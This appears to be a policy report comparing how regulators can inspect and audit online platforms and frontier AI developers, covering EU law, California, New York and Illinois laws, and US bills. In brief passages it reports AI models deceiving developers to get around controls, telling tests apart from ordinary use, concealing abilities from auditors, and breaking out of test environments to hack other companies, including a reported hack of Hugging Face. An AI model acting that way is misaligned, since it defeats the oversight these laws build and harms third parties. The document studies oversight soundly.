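An inspector can read documents, interview staff, query the running system, examine internal data, study source code or model weights, or work inside the company. An inspector usually learns more from the methods later in this list.

California's SB 53 gives outsiders access only to what a company has written down. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents, and send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls among "critical safety incidents", though a developer can report only the deceptions it notices.

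Interviews bring out what nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a safety test.

Queries let an inspector check the company's claims against what the product does. A researcher can open test accounts on a video app, or send a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests. Like safety tests, queries can miss rare problems. If one in every 10,000 videos an app recommends to teenagers promotes self-harm, an inspector who watches 10,000 recommendations on fake teenage accounts has about a 37% chance of seeing no such video.

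A company's internal data would show how often a harm occurred and to whom. These data also include the results of a platform's experiments on its users, or an AI developer's training data and its logs of how staff use unreleased models.

An inspector can learn what an ordinary program will do by reading its source code. A language model gets most of its behaviour from training, so an inspector can learn fairly little from its code about how it will respond. She can't simply read the model's weights either, but with access to them she can run experiments that aren't possible through queries alone. For example, she can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and find out what it can do without its safeguards, or study its internal activity for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

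Inspectors who work inside the company can see decisions as managers make them, and models the public doesn't know about. How much they learn depends on what they are allowed to access. An inspector in another city who has a model's weights would learn more about the model than one at headquarters who has no access to the company's systems.

### What European regulators can demand

Article 58 of the GDPR, a general privacy law, gives national regulators access to all the personal data and other information they need from a company. They can carry out data protection audits and, following national procedural law, enter the company's premises and examine its equipment. They can also order a company to stop processing data. Italy's regulator used that power against OpenAI in March 2023, before the AI Act became law, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

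The GDPR gives regulators extensive inspection powers, but those powers concern personal data. A privacy regulator could examine the conversations a company used to train a chatbot, but would struggle to justify testing whether the chatbot can help someone make a virus.

Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission inspect the premises of a very large online platform, copy its records, and require staff to explain its algorithms and how it handles data. The Commission can bring outside experts, but it needs a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. Article 72 lets it order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, and to explain them, so that it can monitor compliance.

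In its investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, for example, the Commission asked in January 2025 for internal documents about the system that recommends posts, and for access to some of X's technical interfaces so that its staff could study how posts spread. It also ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to the algorithm until the end of that year. A year later it ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, the chatbot built into the network, and opened an investigation after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Platform law can therefore also apply to an AI model that is part of a large platform.

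In the United States, the FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates a company. It sent OpenAI a long demand of this kind in July 2023. But no federal law gives an agency standing power to examine a social network's algorithms.

Antitrust law provides an American precedent for outside inspection of a software company. After Microsoft lost a case over its Windows monopoly, a 2002 court judgment set up a committee of three technical experts to monitor the company. Microsoft had to pay for them, give them a permanent office on its campus, let them interview its staff and show them its source code. The court imposed this monitoring on one company that had broken the law, and the experts could check only whether Microsoft was obeying the judgment, which expired in 2011.

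### Have researchers got their data?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is unusual because it gives researchers as well as officials access to platform data. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit groups, can ask a very large platform for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can apply for internal data, such as records of what the platform recommended to users or the results of tests on a new feature, to study risks to society. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

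The route to public data has worked badly. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, which concerned researchers' access to data, its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data with automated tools, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The decision came almost two years after the Commission opened the case, and X challenged it in the EU's General Court.

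In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers use burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In August 2024 Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track popular posts, and replaced it with one open to fewer people.

Access to internal data took even longer. Vetted researchers could not apply for it until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, about 20 months after the Act became fully applicable. Even a strong legal right to inspect can therefore give outsiders very little for years. Election researchers suffer most, because data that arrives two years after a vote cannot help protect that vote.

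A similar bill in Congress, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have made large platforms share data with approved researchers. Senators from both parties proposed it in 2021 and again in 2023, but it did not pass.

### Two billion lines of TikTok

TikTok offered the American government a source-code review to avoid a ban. Under a draft security agreement of August 2022, the software company Oracle would have examined the app's code, and officials could have suspended the service in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok voluntarily carried out parts of the plan.

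The government rejected the agreement as inadequate. In the later court case over the law that forced TikTok's sale, officials said the code had about 2 billion lines and Oracle would need three years to review it. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, and engineers keep changing the code. Officials also doubted they had the resources to check whether the company was keeping its promises.

TikTok's American joint venture has promised ongoing source-code reviews with Oracle's help. The promise is part of one company's deal, so it doesn't bind other social networks.

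The code that trains and runs a frontier model is much shorter than TikTok's, so reviewers might finish reading it in a reasonable time, but they would learn little about what the model can do.

### The AI Act's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply.

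If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can request access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention the model's weights. The quoted phrase is probably broad enough to include them, but a developer would likely contest that.

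Before demanding access to a model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission must request access in writing and give a legal basis, reasons and a deadline. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers are close to those the Commission already has over large platforms. They go deeper in one respect, because the AI Act explicitly mentions source code, while the Digital Services Act mentions only algorithms and databases. They are weaker in two others, because Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act don't empower the Commission to enter a developer's offices, and the Act gives independent researchers no right to data like the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A professor who wants to study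 X's recommendations has a legal route to X's internal data, but she can study how a frontier model behaved in its developer's private tests only if the developer agrees or the Commission hires her.

### What American bills would add

Supporters of mandatory inspection in the United States argue that voluntary access is too limited. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and allies such as Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Voluntary commitments, they wrote, "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted models to be independently examined both before developers used them internally and before release.

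Under a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025, developers of advanced AI would have to give the government their code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request, Biometric Update reports. The Department of Energy would run the testing, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A developer that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day and could not release the model, even as open source. The text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists giving Congress "empirical data" for future oversight as one of its purposes. The access requirement seems rather heavy for that purpose, since lawmakers could learn a lot from test results without the government holding a copy of the weights.

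The SAFE AI Act would allow even deeper inspection. Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) released it as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them internally or publicly. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

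CAISI could also require a developer to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Platform law contains nothing comparable. Such a limit would be nearly impossible to enforce from outside, because a developer's most capable model may be one that only its own staff use. The best argument for resident evaluators is that they could see whether a developer was observing limits when its public products wouldn't show it.

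The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Jacobs complained in the sponsors' November announcement that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A company hacked in this way could presumably claim compensation from the developer even if nobody had told the model to attack. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also says the draft would impose civil penalties and let states keep stronger laws.

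The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, they would start around the beginning of 2029. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. A delay of this length is ordinary for digital law. Companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR and about 15 months for the full Digital Services Act, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force.

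The other two leading bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it a licensing bill. They report that the revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, though it sets no binding federal safety standards.

| Rule and status | Deepest access | Who gets it | When |
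|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 (in force) | Premises, equipment, personal data | Privacy regulators | Once a company handles personal data |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 (in force) | Premises, databases, algorithms | European Commission | After launch |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (in force) | Internal data | Vetted researchers | After launch |
| Microsoft judgment (expired 2011) | Source code, from an office on campus | Three experts | After a court case |
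| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (in force) | Source code, probably weights | European Commission and its experts | Usually after release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Code, training data, weights | Department of Energy | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside the company | US government | Before internal use or release |

Of the AI proposals, the SAFE AI Act most clearly exceeds what platforms face. No digital law in the table lets officials test a product before the company's own employees may use it, and only the Microsoft judgment placed outsiders on the company's premises. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also exceeds platform law, mainly because of its timing and because a model's weights are nearly the whole product. Neither proposal has had a vote in either chamber. Under the measures in force, a large social network in Europe is at least as open to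 inspection as a frontier developer.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

The usual objection to inspection is that what inspectors see may leak, and the danger depends on what they can access. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model on rented computers without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off. TikTok's source code would be less useful to a thief, who would still lack the app's users and videos. Every additional copy of a model's weights, including one on a government server, is another target for spies.

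This argument is serious when applied to making developers hand over weights, but weaker against inspection in general. Evaluators can work on the developer's own machines, under its security rules, and leave with results instead of files. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would fit that arrangement better than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which developers would deliver material on request. Resident evaluators would add a few more people who could be bribed or tricked, though a developer already trusts many employees with similar access.

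Trade secrets are easier to protect, since a regulator can learn a secret without publishing it. Officials who see confidential information under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act must keep it secret. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request for internal data if complying would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. The platform must suggest another way of providing the data, and the national regulator decides whether to change the request. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure facility where they can analyse records but can't take them away.

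Secrecy rules work less well when inspectors change jobs. An evaluator who spent two years inside one laboratory would know which of its experiments had failed, and a rival would pay well for that knowledge. Congress could restrict where evaluators work afterwards, but that would make it harder to recruit qualified people.

In the best-known privacy scandal involving researcher access, an academic's quiz app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used for political campaigns. The academic got the data through the ordinary access Facebook gave app developers, without the kind of vetting that Article 40 requires, so the scandal is a better argument for vetting researchers than for excluding them. Companies have also used privacy as an excuse to keep researchers out. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University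 researchers who were studying political adverts, citing its privacy order from the FTC. The FTC replied publicly that the order did not prevent good-faith research.

Conversations with chatbots deserve at least as much care, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. But an evaluator testing whether a model can design a pathogen doesn't need to read those conversations. A law could give evaluators access to the model while keeping users' conversations off limits, except in investigations of harm to users.

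The US Constitution also limits inspection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The court allows more freedom to inspect a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, but frontier AI is not one of them. A law that let evaluators open any file at any time would risk being struck down. Limiting them to safety testing and allowing a quick appeal would reduce that risk. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", which suggests that they are aware of the problem.

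Companies also have reason to care whom the inspectors work for. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. They would also depend less on the companies' money. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that had quarrelled with the president might reasonably fear evaluators who answered to his staff, especially if a Commerce Secretary he had appointed could use their findings to block its next model.

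## Would frontier AI audits exceed the audits of online platforms?

European law makes very large online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, but these will be milder in most respects. A general audit duty is much newer in the United States, however, and a draft federal bill would go further than the European rules.

### The parts of an audit

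An auditor is usually a private firm, and how much its opinion is worth depends on how the law sets up the audit.

The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. A regulator can reduce this problem by approving the company's choice, or by collecting the fee and choosing the auditor itself.

The auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed a set of rules, either legal requirements or its own policies. An adequacy audit checks whether those rules are good enough. A developer that promised to test each new model for one afternoon, and did so, would pass a compliance audit but should fail an adequacy audit.

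The evidence in an audit can range from published documents to the model itself. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newspaper had seen company emails, which an auditor who read only OpenAI's published safety framework would not have found.

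Auditors also state how confident they are. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor does fairly light checks and reports that nothing seemed seriously wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough to state, though not guarantee, that the company complied in all important respects.

It also matters who can read the audit report and what happens if its findings are unfavorable. Unfavorable findings might only embarrass the company, or they might give a regulator grounds to fine it.

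### Yearly audits of platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which requires these yearly audits, lets the platform choose its auditor, within limits. The auditor can't provide the platform with services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

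The auditor checks the platform against each of the Act's duties. Some are simple, such as naming a contact point for users, but others call for judgement. For example, the platform's measures against the risks it creates for society must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so the auditor has to judge their adequacy as well as compliance. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and relevant data, and answer questions. The EU's detailed auditing rules require reasonable assurance.

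For each duty the auditor reaches a conclusion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The first platforms to face these audits published the reports in late 2024. Many received a negative overall opinion despite meeting most of their duties. The scoring rule would produce that result even for a fairly careful company. A platform with 50 duties and a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, has only about a 36% chance of meeting them all. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

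Auditors withheld some conclusions, notably on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon have contradicted a firm that cleared a platform, but the public most needed an independent opinion on those matters. Auditors also could not test duties that had not yet taken practical effect, such as the duty to give vetted researchers internal data.

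A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential material. The platform can keep operating in the meantime.

The Commission can use an auditor's findings in its own investigations, but it has not depended on them. It opened cases against X, TikTok and Meta before the first audit reports were due.

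### Facebook's privacy assessors

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, but the FTC had to approve the choice. The assessor had to state whether Facebook's controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that the company was protecting users' information.

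PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively. In that period, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Journalists and a whistleblower made this public in 2018.

The lawyer Megan Gray argued in a 2018 paper on FTC orders that assessments like this were not really audits, because assessors could rely on management's statements. If an assessor checks only the controls a company describes, the report can be clean even when an important control is missing.

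The order that Facebook accepted in 2019 was meant to fix this. The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what management asserts. The FTC can also remove the assessor.

The next assessor was more critical. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The agency cited these findings when it proposed barring Meta, Facebook's parent company, from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta challenged the proposal in court. The new evidence rule probably contributed to the more critical assessment, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the assessor and the programme had both changed since PwC's report.

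Assessments under both orders go to the FTC, and the public has mostly seen redacted copies. They cover only one company's privacy practices.

### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says its audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift away from relying only on what developers report about themselves.

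The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

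The frontier AI audit is mainly a compliance audit. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and describes any important departures. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

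The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep anyone safe. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. A vague commitment to "appropriate testing" would be harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can forbid note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act doesn't specify a level of assurance or require the auditor to test a model.

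Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact it even then. If the developer redacts an important passage, they might have to sue to see it.

A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the attorney general a list of possible violations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the rest of the Act draws heavily on the California and New York laws, so the audit is the main thing that makes it stricter.

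### Licensed auditors in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require large frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with further audits every six months.

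To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if it found that the auditor's methods had become obsolete, or that models the auditor had verified did not reduce catastrophic risk enough.

These auditors would decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Their decision would depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. It passes only if the chance of disaster is below 1%, so two competent auditors who put the chance at 0.5% and 2% would reach opposite conclusions.

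Another odd consequence of the definition is that a more useful model could lawfully be more dangerous. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but a patient who takes a risky drug hopes to benefit from it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack might never have used the model.

The draft would give auditors access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A developer could set reasonable security rules, but the auditor's report to CAISI would have to describe any important limits. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI. Platform auditors in Europe have no comparable duty to correct a report between yearly audits.

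Auditors could also refer violations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI could order extra audits to check another auditor's findings or see whether a developer had made recommended changes. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft would shield auditors from liability. That might attract more firms to auditing, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

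The draft would override some state laws for three years, a clause that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the main provisions on frontier models. If Congress passed the draft before 2028, it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one. An AI safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

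On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that draws on the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It keeps the licensed auditors and has them judge adequacy. It would also let the government block dangerous models, so an unfavorable audit could help stop a release, which no platform audit can do directly.

OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement suggests that at least one developer considers the burden tolerable, but OpenAI may also prefer one federal audit to several state ones. The bill's sponsors promised uniform national standards in place of a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*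 (2026).

Neither measure is close to becoming law. In August, one House Democrat was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Duball reported at the end of that month that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

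### Auditors by 31 December

The White House chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

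The commitment originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee.

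The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. That could work, since an auditor might spend the first month planning. But each company will write its own standards and the audits have no due date, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone learning whether its models are safe.

A public promise can still have some legal force. If a company announced an audit and never got one, the FTC might treat that as deceiving consumers. But the agency would have to choose to bring a case against companies that had made their promise to the president.

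### How sure could an AI auditor be?

The most detailed recent proposal for frontier audits is more ambitious than the Illinois law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, because a well-protected public chatbot tells an outsider little about a more dangerous model that only employees use. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

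| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal information | Already |
| 2 | Months | Part of the model's internals, logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027 |
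| 4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise visits, checks on computing hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for the top two levels assume large investments in research. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Audits at those levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that lies. Only level 4 is meant to rule out serious deception.

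They call level 1 "limited assurance". The audit they recommend as a baseline would therefore provide less certainty than EU law already requires from platform auditors. The two kinds of audit are not fully comparable, because it is easier to be sure that a platform has an advertising archive than that a model can't help someone make a pathogen.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food. Some contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. The claim is right about company accounts, but American social networks have no general duty to undergo safety audits either.

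### Side by side

| Regime and status | Who picks the auditor? | Standard | Evidence and assurance | Who sees the report? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force) | Platform, within strict limits | The Act's duties, including effective risk reduction | Data, premises, answers; reasonable assurance | Public, with redactions | Response within a month; possible EU case |
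| FTC order of 2012 (replaced) | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook's privacy programme | Largely management's statements; reasonable assurance | FTC | Possible FTC case |
| FTC order of 2019 (in force) | Facebook, with FTC approval | Privacy programme and its gaps | Assessor's own sampling and tests | FTC | Possible FTC case |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed; audits from 2028) | Developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | Necessary materials; no set level | Public, with redactions | Possible state lawsuit |
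| Great American AI Act (draft; basis of the FRONTIER Act) | Developer, from a licensed list | The law and adequate risk reduction | Records, staff, systems; CAISI sets minimum requirements | CAISI | Recommended fixes, extra audits, possible fines |
| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | Developer | Developer's own controls | Broad terms only | Board committee reviews progress | No enforcement |

Article 37 is stricter than the Illinois law on almost every part of the audit. The main exception is publication, which Illinois requires within 30 days and Article 37 within three months. The Great American AI Act would go further than Article 37 on audit frequency, the licensing of auditors and the duty to correct old findings.

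In the EU, online platforms have a heavier audit duty than frontier AI developers, because platforms must undergo a yearly independent audit and the AI Act does not require one of developers. Critics are therefore wrong to call AI audits unprecedented in Europe.

They have a better case in the United States, where no federal law requires audits of social networks in general. But California's privacy regulator will require yearly cybersecurity audits from many businesses that handle a lot of personal data, with the first reports from the largest due in April 2028. A company can use its own staff for those audits if they are sufficiently independent, so Illinois's audit requirement is stricter on that point.

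### Is there a standard to audit against?

Critics object that an audit needs an agreed standard and AI safety doesn't have one. An accountant can check a company's revenue against rules that the profession has refined for decades, but no such rules determine how much testing a frontier model needs.

Illinois largely avoids the problem by having the auditor check whether the developer did what it promised. If a developer promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, an auditor can find out whether the developer ran the test, who saw the result and whether anybody overruled it. This is useful even if experts disagree about what level of risk is safe, because it would catch a developer that skipped its own tests to meet a launch date.

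Platform audits in Europe also began without settled standards. The Digital Services Act doesn't define an "effective" measure against election manipulation, for example, and platforms give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. The audit reports are uneven, but they have identified specific failures that the platform then had to respond to publicly.

The objection is much stronger against adequacy audits. Under the Great American AI Act, each auditor would propose its own tests, so two developers with equally risky models could get different results. Developers would prefer the more lenient auditor. CAISI could limit this by setting strict minimum requirements, but to do so it would need the standard that doesn't yet exist.

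An auditor can handle this better than a licensing authority because an audit opinion can describe uncertainty, whereas a licence must be granted or refused. An auditor can usefully report, for example, that the tests found no dangerous ability but would miss one that the model concealed. An audit loses much of this advantage if the government uses its opinion to decide whether to block a model, as it might under the revised FRONTIER Act.

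### Do paid auditors go easy on their clients?

The best evidence that auditors report more truthfully when they are independent comes from outside digital technology. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

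The European audits show that auditors don't always give good opinions to the clients who pay them, since many of the platforms that paid for audits got negative ones. But an auditor risks little by giving a negative opinion when many other platforms get one too. A firm would find it harder to be the only one to tell a client that its flagship model is too dangerous.

Frontier auditors may also depend more on each client than platform auditors do. A large accounting firm has thousands of customers and can afford to lose Facebook, but a specialist that audits two of the few frontier developers could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. The Illinois law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve the same developer or stop a developer from replacing an auditor that criticized it the next year.

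Brundage and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They want rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Great American AI Act already includes one element of the Gujarat experiment, because CAISI could order a second audit to reproduce the findings of the first.

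A central fund would be easy to set up for so few companies. Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its law. The state could add the auditors' fees to that bill and choose the auditors itself, though it would then need staff who could recognise a good auditor.

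## Who would be covered, and what penalties would they face?

California and New York aim their frontier AI laws at a handful of companies, and the maximum fines are tiny for companies that large. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, covers millions of organisations, and European regulators can fine the largest technology companies billions of dollars.

### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

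Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they must not punish safety staff who disclose serious dangers. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Their report on each model must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments.

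The attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and published nothing would break the law but owe no fine under it. Under the revenue test, some very rich companies also count as small. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would have only the lighter duties, however dangerous the model was.

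New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. It will require large developers to publish a safety framework, register with a new state office and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Both laws also define incidents narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply. This is probably because most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A break-in that hurts nobody and causes less damage than that usually won't qualify, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

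Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the same hack was reportable in Europe, but that future ones may not be. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack.

### The other thresholds

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter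 duties, such as keeping technical documents and summarising their training data.

The Digital Services Act sets its threshold by number of users, at 45 million a month, or about a tenth of the EU's population. Some AI products have that many users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 120 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature each month.

The GDPR and COPPA can apply to businesses of any size, but neither covers purely private activity such as keeping a family address book. A dentist with a patient list must follow the GDPR. COPPA's coverage depends on a product's audience, so it includes a two-person company that makes a colouring app for six-year-olds but not a much larger company that makes accounting software.

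| Law and status | Who has the main duties | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, full duties (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 5 to 10 companies |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 5 to 10 companies |
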